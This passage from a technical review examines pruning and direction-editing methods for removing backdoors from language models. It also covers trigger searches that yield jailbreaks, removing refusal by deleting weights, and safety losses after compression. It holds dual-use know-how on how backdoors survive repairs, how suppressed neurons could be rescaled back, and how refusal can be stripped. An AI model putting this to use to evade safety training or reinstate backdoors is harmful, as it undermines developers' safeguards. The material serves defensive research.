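Deleting the selected neurons destroyed the ability to write code, so they were not unused, whatever their role in the backdoor. The coding score is also useless for choosing $\alpha$. In Qwen3-8B, it varies by less than two points between $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, while attack success goes from under 5% to 78%.

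Multiplying weights by 0.1 also suppresses their content without removing it, because the weights stay in the same proportions. Anyone who knows which neurons were scaled could multiply their weights by ten to restore them, apart from rounding errors. Further training might restore them too, but Li and colleagues report no retraining test.

### Testing on triggers the search did not find

Li and colleagues tested DeCNIP on 712 harmful requests not used in the search. They counted an attack as successful only if one classifier rated the answer unsafe and another confirmed that it followed the request. With the strings that DeCNIP had found, the average success rate across the five main models fell from 65.2% to 2.9%, the basis for their claim of a reduction of over 95%. Their detailed results differ from this summary for two of the models and give an average of 3.4%, a reduction of just under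 95%. The reduction was below 90% in both Llama 2 models, with the larger one falling from 56.5% to 7.3%.

On average, the models kept about 97% of their original performance on tests of conversation, coding and everyday instructions. Some losses were larger, such as the drop in Llama-3.1-8B's conversation score from 7.89 to 7.24 out of 10.

Many different strings can set off a backdoor, so weakening the neurons behind a few of them might leave others working. Li and colleagues checked this with the planted triggers, which the search had never found, and these succeeded only 2.5% of the time after the repair. This is good evidence that the effect extends beyond the strings DeCNIP used.

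However, each model had only one planted trigger to test, and Li and colleagues did not repeat the search on the repaired models. A new search might find strings that bypass the weakened neurons. A real defender could run this search, because it needs only the tools that DeCNIP already uses.

### Jailbreaks that look like triggers

The gibberish strings may be jailbreaks rather than triggers. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer harmful requests, and it can work on models with no backdoor. Hughes and colleagues found that searches of this kind tend to produce jailbreaks.

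Their benchmark, ToxScreen, contains roughly 800 backdoored models with one to 70 billion parameters, along with matched models trained on the same data without the poisoned examples. Some of the backdoors make a model answer harmful requests or label them as safe. Others make its tone very negative, either in general or only about one named person. The triggers range from the word "pls" to writing in Gen-Z slang. The backdoor against the named person has no trigger phrase, since it activates whenever that person comes up. Hughes and colleagues assume that a defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model and doesn't know the trigger.

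Three other search methods use gradients to choose tokens, as DeCNIP's does. In tests, none of them recovered a planted trigger, and they converged instead on generic jailbreak strings.

If DeCNIP's strings are also jailbreaks, the neurons it weakens may be ones that any successful jailbreak relies on. This could explain why weakening them also stopped the planted triggers. The protection would still be useful, but it might not work against backdoors with other purposes, such as inserting code. All four attacks in the DeCNIP tests had the same purpose, so the tests don't show whether it would. Running the search on clean copies of the same models would help determine whether the strings are jailbreaks, because strings that work equally well there cannot depend on the backdoor.

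Trying tokens one at a time worked better in ToxScreen, but Hughes and colleagues had included the planted trigger among the roughly 24,000 candidates. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Tokens other than the trigger sometimes had high success rates too. In one backdoored version of Llama-3.1-8B, the median non-trigger candidate led to harmful answers on 53% of prompts.

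To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues propose a further measurement. Let $B$ be the strength of the refusal signal in the model's activations, $\theta$ the weights and $x$ the input. They compute

$$\sigma_1(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x} \right\rVert, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

where $x_c$ is a prompt with candidate $c$ added and $x_\varnothing$ is the same prompt without it. The quantity $\sigma_1$ measures how much a small change in the input can alter the refusal signal's dependence on the weights. If a trigger routes the computation around the refusal mechanism, this dependence should weaken and $\rho$ should fall. Keeping only candidates with $\rho \leq 0.80$ eliminated most of the jailbreak-like tokens and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The same measurement on DeCNIP's strings would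 show which group they resemble.

ToxScreen supports the finding that phrases other than the planted triggers can set off a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor into one version of Llama-3.1-8B, using phrases for Joe Biden, such as "President Biden", as triggers. The names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set it off, with success rates of up to 97%. A defender who removed only the response to the planted phrases could leave a much broader backdoor in place.

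### Pruning without information about the backdoor

Hughes and colleagues also tested whether pruning could remove backdoors without any search for triggers. They expected general abilities to be spread widely through a model, because it learns them from huge amounts of varied text, while a backdoor from a short fine-tuning run might sit in a small part. They tried five pruning strategies: removing attention heads, feed-forward layers, the smallest weights across the whole model, the smallest weights within each layer, or random weights. With each strategy, they removed 0%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the components.

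The table gives their main results, averaged over models and triggers. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing scores about 0.25.

| Backdoor | Pruning | Attack success | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | none | 21% | about 0.58 |
| Answers harmful requests | 50% of attention heads | 10% | 0.43–0.45 |
| Answers harmful requests | 50% of feed-forward layers | 7% | 0.43–0.45 |
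| Answers harmful requests | 50% of individual weights | 2% | 0.30 |
| Very negative tone | none | 46% | 0.58 |
| Very negative tone | 50% of heads or layers | 26% | 0.44 |
| Very negative tone | 90% | 61–81% | 0.24 |

Removing half the heads or layers lowered the MMLU score by a quarter, and each backdoor still partly worked. The table shows no case where pruning reduced attack success while leaving MMLU almost unchanged, which is what we would expect if a backdoor were in spare parts. Liu and colleagues saw that pattern in image classifiers in 2018, with accuracy in place of MMLU.

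For the negative-tone backdoor, the MMLU score and the backdoor's success rate fell by nearly the same proportion, once the MMLU score is corrected for guessing. The model kept $(0.44 - 0.25)/(0.58 - 0.25) = 58\%$ of its score above chance, and the backdoor kept $26/46 = 57\%$ of its success rate. Hughes and colleagues conclude that this backdoor is at least as spread out as general ability.

They interpret the harmful-request result differently, as a sign that this backdoor sits in a smaller part of the network. It did weaken faster, keeping 33% to 48% of its success rate while the model kept 55% to 61% of its MMLU score above chance. But the model may still need a small part of the network, as DeCNIP's neurons show. The scoring could also exaggerate how much the backdoor weakened. An attack counts only if a classifier judges that the answer carries out the harmful request, and a damaged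 model may be unable to write such an answer even if the backdoor remains.

The rise to 61–81% at the highest level of pruning is harder to explain. At that level the model scored no better than chance on MMLU, so it probably was no longer detecting a trigger and responding with gloomy but coherent text. ToxScreen uses another language model to judge whether a response is strongly negative, and that judge may be unreliable on incoherent text. Measuring the same pruned models on prompts without the trigger would show whether the backdoor had grown stronger.

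The averages also include backdoors that hardly worked to begin with. In the seven-billion-parameter model, for instance, even the strongest negative-tone backdoor succeeded only 5% of the time. As Hughes and colleagues describe them, none of the five strategies ranks components by their activity on clean inputs, so the experiment does not directly test pruning dormant neurons. But it does show that pruning large amounts of a language model at random or by size is a poor way to remove a backdoor.

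### Removing a direction instead of neurons

Kim and colleagues change combinations of neurons instead of individual ones. The activations passed between layers are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a fixed combination of the numbers. In the earlier example, where two neurons each carried signals for both code and text, the code signal was a direction, and pruning single neurons could not isolate it.

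The NEEDLE method assumes that the defender knows the trigger and where it goes in the prompt. It averages the activations over the response tokens for 100 prompts, with and without the trigger. To get the backdoor direction $b$, it takes the difference between the two averages, subtracts the part parallel to the average without the trigger, and scales the result to length 1. The simplest repair would be to subtract $b\,(b^\top W)$ from every matrix $W$ that writes a layer's output, so that the layer can no longer write anything along $b$.

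This repair would also weaken the model's ability to refuse harmful requests, because the backdoor direction overlaps with the directions that control refusal. Kim and colleagues found four refusal directions by comparing 100 refused requests with 100 that the model had answered. They measured the overlap on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

| Backdoor | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
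| Insults the user | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Inserts a line of code | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0.62 | 0.86 |

A random direction in a space of 2,500 dimensions, roughly the size in these models, would score about 0.04. The high overlap in the bottom row is expected, since that backdoor produces refusals. The insult backdoor's overlap with the main refusal direction is only 0.11 in Gemma and 0.29 in Qwen, so most of its overlap lies outside that direction.

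NEEDLE therefore removes the backdoor direction while keeping the refusal directions fixed. If the columns of $R$ are the four refusal directions, the edit is

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}, \qquad u = b - RR^\top b$$

The vector $u$ is the component of $b$ orthogonal to the refusal directions. The edited matrix's output has no component along $b$, because $b^\top u = \lVert u\rVert^2$, and its components along the refusal directions are unchanged, because $R^\top u = 0$.

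Suppose there are only two dimensions, the refusal direction is $(1, 0)$, the backdoor direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and a layer writes $(2, 1)$. The simple repair changes this to $(0.8, -0.6)$, which removes the backdoor part but reduces the refusal signal from 2 to 0.8. NEEDLE changes it to $(2, -1.5)$, which also removes the backdoor part but keeps the refusal signal at 2. NEEDLE's change is slightly larger overall, and the difference grows as the two directions get closer together.

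NEEDLE applies the edit to layers 12 to 34 in order, correcting at each layer for the effects of earlier edits on refusal. Kim and colleagues tested it on the three backdoors in the table, each with two different triggers. Average attack success fell from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen, while general ability fell by less than 1%. The highest remaining attack success rate was 15.5%, for a backdoor that makes Qwen refuse harmless requests. In that case, the direction to remove nearly coincides with the directions to keep. For one insult backdoor in Gemma, NEEDLE raised the rate of harmful responses by 5.8 points, compared with 14.0 points for a repair that ignored refusal.

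After the edit, the code backdoor did not appear in any of the four tests, each of which used 200 prompts. By the $3/n$ rule, its success rate in each test is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence, provided the prompts resemble those the model receives in use.

Part of the backdoor may still be in the weights. When Kim and colleagues translated the backdoor directions into words, they got "stupid" and "idiot" for the insult backdoor and "KEY" and "SECRET" for the code backdoor, along with some fragments of the triggers. The directions therefore seem to represent mainly the unwanted response. The first 11 layers are unchanged and may still recognise the trigger. Rescaling can reverse DeCNIP's edit but not NEEDLE's, because NEEDLE's edited matrices no longer contain $b^\top W$. But training might rebuild the connection, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge they did not test this.

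### Equal scores with and without the backdoor

Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four other defences. Two use ordinary fine-tuning, one on clean examples and the other on the same examples with the trigger added to the prompts. CROW fine-tunes the model with a penalty that keeps activations similar from one layer to the next. BD-VAX plants artificial backdoors in copies of the model to learn which components to suppress, then fine-tunes the model. The table shows the results for Gemma with the code backdoor and the trigger "BadMagic". General ability is the average score on five benchmarks.

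| Treatment | General ability | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 98.5% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 65.3% | 98.0% |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger added | 65.9% | 84.0% |
| BD-VAX | 66.9% | 29.5% |
| CROW | 54.0% | 2.5% |
| NEEDLE | 66.0% | 0.0% |

The untreated model and the one repaired with NEEDLE differ by 0.1 points in ability and by 98.5 points in attack success. A defender who chose by highest ability score would pick BD-VAX and keep a backdoor that works almost a third of the time.

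Fine-tuning was not effective here even when the defender knew the trigger. This is probably because the backdoor activates only when the trigger appears in a request for code, and the fine-tuning examples were general instructions. The attacker's training data had already taught the model to answer triggered requests normally when they did not involve code, so the fine-tuning mostly repeated that training. NEEDLE had an advantage because Kim and colleagues used coding prompts to find this backdoor's direction. The defender therefore needs to know what kind of request the backdoor affects as well as its trigger.

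### Why the verdicts differ

The size and age of the models explain little of the disagreement. Li et al. and Hughes et al. both used Llama-3.1-8B, and their largest models both have 70 billion parameters. DeCNIP did worst on the Llama 2 models, which date from 2023, so there is no sign that it works only on older models. There is less evidence for NEEDLE on large models. The largest model it was tested on has 12 billion parameters and contained a single backdoor, whose attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.5%.

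The defender's knowledge of the backdoor matters more. A general pruning method that Li and colleagues tested for comparison left average attack success at 30% and reduced the coding score of Llama-3.1-8B from 49% to 2%. This agrees with Hughes and colleagues' finding that pruning works badly without information about the backdoor. DeCNIP gets that information from strings that bring out harmful answers, and NEEDLE gets it from the trigger itself.

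The measures of success also differ. For the insult backdoor, Kim and colleagues looked for a few fixed words and phrases such as "stupid", so an edited model that used other insults could pass. The other two studies used classifiers that can recognise harmful answers in any wording, but a model that has become too damaged to give a harmful answer also passes.

All three studies test their repairs with triggers that the researchers planted. An auditor of an unfamiliar model has no known triggers to test with. If she tries likely strings and nothing happens, the backdoor may be gone or she may have tried the wrong strings. If a string works, it may be a jailbreak rather than a backdoor trigger. To test for the backdoor against a named person, she would have to guess who that person is.

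Ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to help a defender detect a backdoor. The backdoored models in ToxScreen scored within about 2.5% of their clean counterparts on average. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed by up to 10%, and Hughes and colleagues suggest using this difference as a warning sign. But they measured it against matched clean models, which the defender in their scenario does not have.

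To get around the problem, a defender could try removing the backdoors whose triggers are known and hope that unknown ones disappear with them. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) studies this possibility in models with eight planted backdoors, each with its own trigger of three random words. Two switch the output to French or German, for example, and two others change it to upper or lower case. The researchers remove one backdoor at a time and measure how the attack success of the other seven changes.

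## Pruned models that pass the test but behave differently

Pruning can change a model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend. It can give the model a new skill, weaken its refusal of harmful requests, or change how it does a task it could already do. The usual benchmark scores may not reveal any of these changes.

### Teaching a skill by deletion

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, improved language models at mathematics by setting weights to zero and changing nothing else. Their method, Deletion Tuning, acts on one weight matrix in each feed-forward layer, called the gate projection. In the models they used, a feed-forward layer computes

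$$W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Each neuron's value from $W_{\text{up}}$ is multiplied by a gate that can let it through or block it, so deleting a gate weight changes when that happens.

Deletion Tuning gives every gate weight $W_{ij}$ a trainable number $G_{ij}$ and, during training, replaces the weight with

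$$\widetilde W_{ij} = W_{ij}\;\sigma(\alpha\, G_{ij}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The factor $\sigma(\alpha G_{ij})$ is near 1 when $G_{ij}$ is positive and near 0 when it is negative. Raising $\alpha$ from 1,000 to 10,000 during training pushes values in between toward 0 or 1. After training, weights with a positive $G_{ij}$ keep their original values and the others become zero.

The starting values come from Wanda, an existing pruning method that scores each weight by

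$$s_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $X_j$ holds the values that reach the weight on a set of sample prompts. A weight of 0.5 that receives inputs of size 2 scores 1.0, while a weight of 2 that receives inputs of size 0.1 scores only 0.2. A weight with a dormant input therefore scores close to zero, however large it is. Lu and colleagues start $G_{ij}$ near −0.03 for the lowest-scoring 1 in 2,048 weights and near +0.03 for the rest, with some random variation.

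This deletes about 0.18% of the gate weights before training begins. Gate weights make up a little over a fifth of these models, so that is about 0.04% of all weights. The final share is about the same, so training mainly changed which weights were deleted, not how many.

In the main experiments, the model wrote several answers to each maths problem, a program checked them, and training made the better ones more likely. The table shows the accuracy of three Llama models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. "Wanda only" is the best result from deleting the lowest-scoring gate weights without training, out of eight deletion levels from one half to 1 in 8,192.

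| Model | Original | Wanda only | Deletion Tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Share of all weights deleted by Deletion Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 1.2% | 1.6% | 54.4% | 60.5% | 0.035% |
| Llama 3B | 53.5% | 52.5% | 81.5% | 82.5% | 0.042% |
| Llama 8B | 60.3% | 60.7% | 83.6% | 83.2% | 0.046% |

The smallest model gained 53.2 points. Average accuracy on six other benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval, stayed within one point of the original in all three models. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered that average by 1.3 to 3.1 points.

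### Releasing an ability or writing a new one

Deleting weights can improve a model if some of them lower the right answer's score. Suppose one weight adds 3 to that score, another subtracts 2.5, and the wrong answer scores 1. The right answer scores only 0.5, so the model chooses the wrong one. Deleting the second weight raises the right answer's score to 3, so the model now chooses it, although the deletion added no knowledge.

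Results from repeated attempts give some evidence that this happened in the 8B model. Before deletion, it solved 53.2% of the problems on a single random attempt and 95.3% within 128 attempts. After Deletion Tuning, the figures were 81.8% and 99.6%. The original model could already produce a correct answer to almost every problem, and deletion mostly made correct answers more frequent, though some of the original model's correct answers may have been lucky.

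The evidence is less clear for the other models. On a mixture of maths tests, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 74.0% of problems within 128 attempts before deletion and 80.1% after, so it may have gained some new ability. The 1B model's jump is also hard to interpret. Its score of 1.2% is far below the next larger model's 53.5%, and part of the gain may come from learning to present answers in the format the checking program accepts. Lu and colleagues don't report results from repeated attempts for that model.

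Choosing what to delete is also a way to store information. The list of deletions for the 8B model takes up 8.4 MB even when compressed, which leaves room for training to store new information in it. "Releasing a held-back ability" is a reasonable description of much of the 8B result, but a learned pattern of deletions can do more than that.

The result means that pruning can bring out hidden content as well as remove it. Accidental gains of this size seem unlikely, since Wanda alone never raised a maths score by more than 2.4 points. But the six benchmarks used to check for side effects did not test whether the models still refused harmful requests.

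### Removing refusal while keeping general ability

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, but the model often keeps the ability to answer them. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues asked how much of a model they would have to delete before it stopped refusing. In two Llama 2 chat models, they estimated how much each weight mattered for refusing harmful requests and for following ordinary instructions, then removed weights that mattered only for refusal.

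When Wei and colleagues removed less than 3% of a model's weights, the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from zero to over 90%, while its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 originally. When they removed a small set of directions instead of individual weights, the model failed to refuse 71% to 97% of harmful requests, depending on how they presented the requests, and its average accuracy was still 0.58.

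The results with directions are the more worrying of the two, because an accuracy of 0.5 is closer to chance than it looks. Three of the six tests offer two possible answers and three offer four, so guessing would score 0.375 on average. A fall from 0.58 to 0.5 is therefore a loss of almost 40% of the model's score above chance. The measure of refusal is also crude, since it counts any response without a standard refusal phrase, even a garbled one, as a success for the attacker.

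Refusal and general ability also overlap, as the backdoor and refusal directions did in Kim and colleagues' work. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights most important for refusal without sparing those needed for ordinary tasks, accuracy fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. The small share of weights they could remove without this loss of accuracy is therefore only part of what the model uses to refuse.

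Deletion can also make a model safer. Removing the weights that mattered least for refusal made the models slightly more resistant to one kind of attack. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports a larger effect from deleting weights chosen for their link to unsafe answers. The share of unsafe answers fell from 24.2% to 4.3% in one Mistral model and from 15.8% to 3.8% in another, while the models stayed useful. In a smaller model, deleting 3% of the weights in a single pass cut the usefulness score from 8.07 to 2.70, so how the weights are deleted matters as well as how many.

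### Safety after ordinary compression

Wei and colleagues were looking for the weights responsible for refusal. Pruning for compression instead keeps the weights that matter for general text, but several recent studies have found that it can still change safety behaviour.

In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) pruned three chat models and tested them on 12,148 questions about people of different ages, religions, races and so on. Each question leaves out the information needed to answer it, so the correct choice is always "unknown". One of the other two choices matches a stereotype. The table shows the results of pruning with Wanda.

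| Model | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, 50% pruned | Stereotyped answers, original | Stereotyped answers, 50% pruned | Stereotyped answers, 70% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 8.94 | 13.10 | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.37 | 4.52 | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.44 | 5.66 | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% |

At 50% pruning, Mistral-7B has by far the smallest change in perplexity of the three models, 3.5%, but the only large change in stereotyped answers. A developer who used perplexity to choose the model least affected by pruning would pick the one whose behaviour had changed most.

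The 70% results are less informative. A model that chose at random among the three answers would give the stereotyped one 33% of the time, almost exactly Gemma's score. Gemma may therefore have lost the ability to recognise an unanswerable question without becoming more inclined towards stereotypes. Random choice can't explain Mistral's 51.9%, which shows that pruning can have this effect, but one model out of three isn't enough to show that it usually does.

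Other tests found changes at lighter pruning levels. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that deleting the smallest 10% or 20% of weights destabilised safety training to varying degrees across models. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025), ordinary 20% pruning raised a Llama 2 chat model's toxicity score from about 0.0075 to 0.044. A version that kept the components important for safety barely changed the score. Toxicity fell again at heavier pruning levels, possibly because the text was too incoherent to count as toxic.

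Compression can also undo unlearning. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a finding that rounding models' weights restored up to 83% of the unlearned information. This is probably because many unlearning methods change each weight only slightly. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.73 to 0.71, for example, both values round to 0.7. The information can then return without any retraining, and testing the unlearned model before rounding would not reveal the problem.

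An attacker can exploit such changes. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that harmful behaviour can appear in a model only after pruning, so safety tests of the original model do not cover the pruned one.

### The same parts, doing something else

The components behind a behaviour may survive pruning but work differently afterwards. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, tested this on GPT-2, using a task for which earlier researchers had mapped the circuit, meaning the set of components that carry it out. Given a sentence such as "Anna and Tom met for lunch, and Tom handed the keys to", the model should continue with "Anna". The circuit consists of 26 attention heads, which are mostly responsible for this prediction.

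Faumi and Sumanathilaka deleted 30% of the feed-forward neurons and none of the attention heads. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7%. Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so the model now systematically preferred the wrong name. The heads that normally copy the right name were attending to the wrong one. The circuit would still have passed a check that only confirmed its 26 heads were present.

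Perplexity also gave the wrong ranking. It rose from 11.5 to 74.6 in this model and to 140.1 in one that had lost 30% of its heads at random, although the second model scored higher on the names, at 36.4%. Both increases are large enough to fail a performance check, so perplexity would show that the models were damaged, but not what kind of damage each had.

### Circuits found by pruning

Pruning is also a way to find circuits. If a model can still do a task after losing all but a few components, those components might be how it does the task. This inference also matters for removing hidden information, because a developer could use it to locate a behaviour.

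In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes its role easier to trace. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether text that began with a double quotation mark should end with a single or a double one.

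For each task, they learned a mask that kept as few nodes (neurons or similarly small parts) as possible while holding the error at 0.15. That error corresponds to giving the right answer a typical probability of $e^{-0.15}$, or 86%. They fixed each deleted node at its average activation on the training text instead of setting it to zero. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and nine connections.

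Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test. Deleting only the circuit's nodes severely damaged the model's performance on the task. They also used one circuit to predict a new failure. The circuit for closing nested lists appeared to count opening brackets by averaging over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a long list would dilute the count and cause mistakes. The unpruned model did make these mistakes on long lists.

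In February 2026, a researcher who had reproduced much of this work on short stories argued that the pruned circuits can be unfaithful, meaning that they do the task in a different way from the original model. Sparse models did have smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But several tests gave reasons for doubt:

- **A nonsense task.** The researcher pruned a model to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when", where "he" or "she" belonged. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10.
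- **Missing attention.** On the ordinary pronoun task, the original model used an attention head that looked back at the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, and the circuit worked only because the remaining nodes responded to little except names.
- **Changed roles.** One node responded to men's names in the original model and to women's names in the pruned one.
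- **New inputs.** Another task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. All the pruning examples paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the original model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong.

The nonsense task is similar to Deletion Tuning on a small scale. In both, an optimiser searches for a set of deletions that makes the model produce the wanted answers, and it can find one even if the original model didn't produce them. A pruned circuit's success at its task is therefore weak evidence about the original model, because the search selected for that success.

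Layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations to a standard size, may be part of the explanation. Suppose the signal for the right answer is 1 out of a total of 10, or a tenth of the rescaled activations. If pruning reduces the signal to 0.2 and the total to 0.4, the signal makes up half of the rescaled activations, even though 80% of it is gone. When the researcher held the scaling at its original values, the circuits needed many more nodes. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image models. Pruned models appeared to have much simpler circuits than the unpruned model. But when the scaling was held fixed and the circuits were matched for how accurately they reproduced the model, the pruned models' circuits were slightly larger.

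Fixing the scaling made circuits handle new inputs better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one. In the comments, another researcher described the same problem in a different method of analysis. In a large network, a search can reach almost any result with very few nodes left by deleting individually important nodes whose effects cancel out. The commenter proposed deleting random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the supposedly unneeded nodes, instead of all of them at once. If those nodes are irrelevant, the circuit should work whichever of them are present. The commenter warned that the choice of subsets needs limits, because an unrestricted adversary could exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit.

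Another commenter asked whether the doubts were just the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large untrained network contains small networks that learn well when trained alone. The commenter's view was that anyone who searches enough random parts will eventually find a useful one, and that this doesn't make studying the parts pointless. The reply was that the hypothesis involves training the small network after finding it, whereas earlier work on images had obtained good performance by masking random weights without training them. The commenter accepted the correction.

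The criticism is strong against the claim that a small circuit that performs a task well must be the one the model itself uses. It is weaker against Gao and colleagues' best evidence, the failure on long lists, because they observed that failure in the unpruned model. The replication also set deleted nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than the averages Gao and colleagues used. Its author thought averages might have been more faithful, though they would have added about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues say that their deletion test is "not a perfect measure of faithfulness". Neither the criticism nor this caveat shows that training sparse models is a mistake.

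### Comparing a pruned model with the original

A fuller check after pruning would measure task accuracy, then test safety behaviour, and then compare the pruned model's outputs with the original's on the same inputs. The safety test should include harmful requests, to see whether the model still refuses them, and harmless ones, to see whether it now refuses too often. It should also check that the answers are coherent, because a damaged model can look safe when its answers are merely incoherent.

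The original and pruned models' answers should be compared question by question. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. After pruning, six right answers become wrong and five wrong ones become right. Accuracy falls by only one point, although at least 11 answers have changed. Rath and Maliakkal cite a study of rounded models in which 5% to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong while accuracy fell by less than 2%. In their own test of a Mistral model, the original never gave the stereotyped answer in five attempts on 8,632 questions. After 50% pruning, the model gave that answer at least once on 41% of them.

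Correct answers are only one feature of the output. A more general measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities,

$$D = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the original and the pruned model give to token $v$. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. Lu and colleagues used this measure on GSM8K, and it stayed at or below 0.05 under Deletion Tuning, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 1.0 in the 1B model and 1.5 in the 8B one.

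A model's behaviour can change a lot even when the average divergence is low. If 0.05 were the divergence between whole answers, the share of correct answers could differ by at most $\sqrt{0.05/2}$, or about 16 points. But the 8B model improved by nearly 29 points on single random attempts, so 0.05 must be an average over tokens. Small differences at each token add up over a long answer.

The difference can also be concentrated in one token. Suppose the first token of a 200-token refusal decides whether the model refuses. If pruning lowers the probability of that token from 99% to 1% and leaves the other 199 predictions unchanged, the divergence at the first token is 4.5, but the average is only 0.023. That average is below Lu and colleagues' limit of 0.05, even though the pruned model has almost stopped refusing. Testers should therefore report the largest differences as well as the average,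 and measure both on harmful requests as well as ordinary text.

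## Training a model so that the unwanted part can be cut out

The methods described so far search a trained network for the components that hold the unwanted content. This search often fails because ordinary training spreads a skill over many neurons that are also used for other skills. A developer who trains the model can instead set some components aside before training, direct the unwanted content into them, and delete them at the end.

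### Masking the updates

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a general way to do this:

1. Choose the components to delete later.
2. Label some of the training examples that contain the unwanted content.
3. Train the network, but stop the labelled examples from changing any component that will stay.
4. Delete the chosen components.

In its simplest form, the update for weight $\theta_j$ on example $z$ is

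$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j(z)\,\frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $L$ the error. The mask $m_j(z)$ is 1 if the example may change the weight and 0 if it may not. Ordinary training has a mask of 1 everywhere. The mask affects only learning, so the network still uses all its weights to make each prediction.

For example, suppose a network with two weights predicts $\hat y = r x_1 + f x_2$, where $f$ is the weight to delete later. Both weights start at 0, the error is $\tfrac12(\hat y - y)^2$, and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.5. An ordinary example has inputs $(1, 0)$ and correct answer 1. The prediction is 0, so one step raises $r$ to 0.5 and leaves $f$ at 0. A labelled example has inputs $(1, 1)$ and correct answer 3. The prediction is now 0.5, which is 2.5 too low. An ordinary step would add 1.25 to both weights, but the mask lets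 only $f$ change.

| Treatment of the second example | r | f | Answer to it after deleting f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Routed to f | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Left out of training | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

After deletion, the routed network is identical to one that never trained on the second example. If nobody labels that example, some of what the network learned from it stays in $r$, as the top row shows.

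The match is exact only because the ordinary example does not use $f$. In a real network, ordinary examples also pass through the components set aside, and the other weights adapt to them, so deleting those components does some damage.

### Testing for the information itself

Cloud and colleagues first tried routing on an autoencoder for handwritten digits. Its encoder compresses each image into 32 numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the image from them. The researchers masked the gradients so that the digits 0 to 4 shaped only the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 only the last 16. They also penalised large values in the encoding to make the two halves specialise.

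To check the result, they trained a second decoder, called a certificate, to reconstruct all ten digits from the second half alone. Training the certificate did not change the encoding. Over 20 runs, the main decoder reproduced every digit well. The certificate reproduced 5 to 9 but gave nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

This is a more direct check than measuring the main decoder's output, because a decoder can fail to use information in its input. The certificate was given examples of the missing digits, and its training rewarded using any trace of them in the encoding. The check is also hard to pass. When Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder on only five of the digits, its encoding still allowed good reconstructions of the other five, so leaving digits out of training would not have been enough to keep information about them out of the encoding.

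A failed reconstruction doesn't prove that the information is gone, since a more powerful decoder might succeed. The certificate also tests only the encoding, not the encoder's earlier layers, which serve both halves and still process all ten digits.

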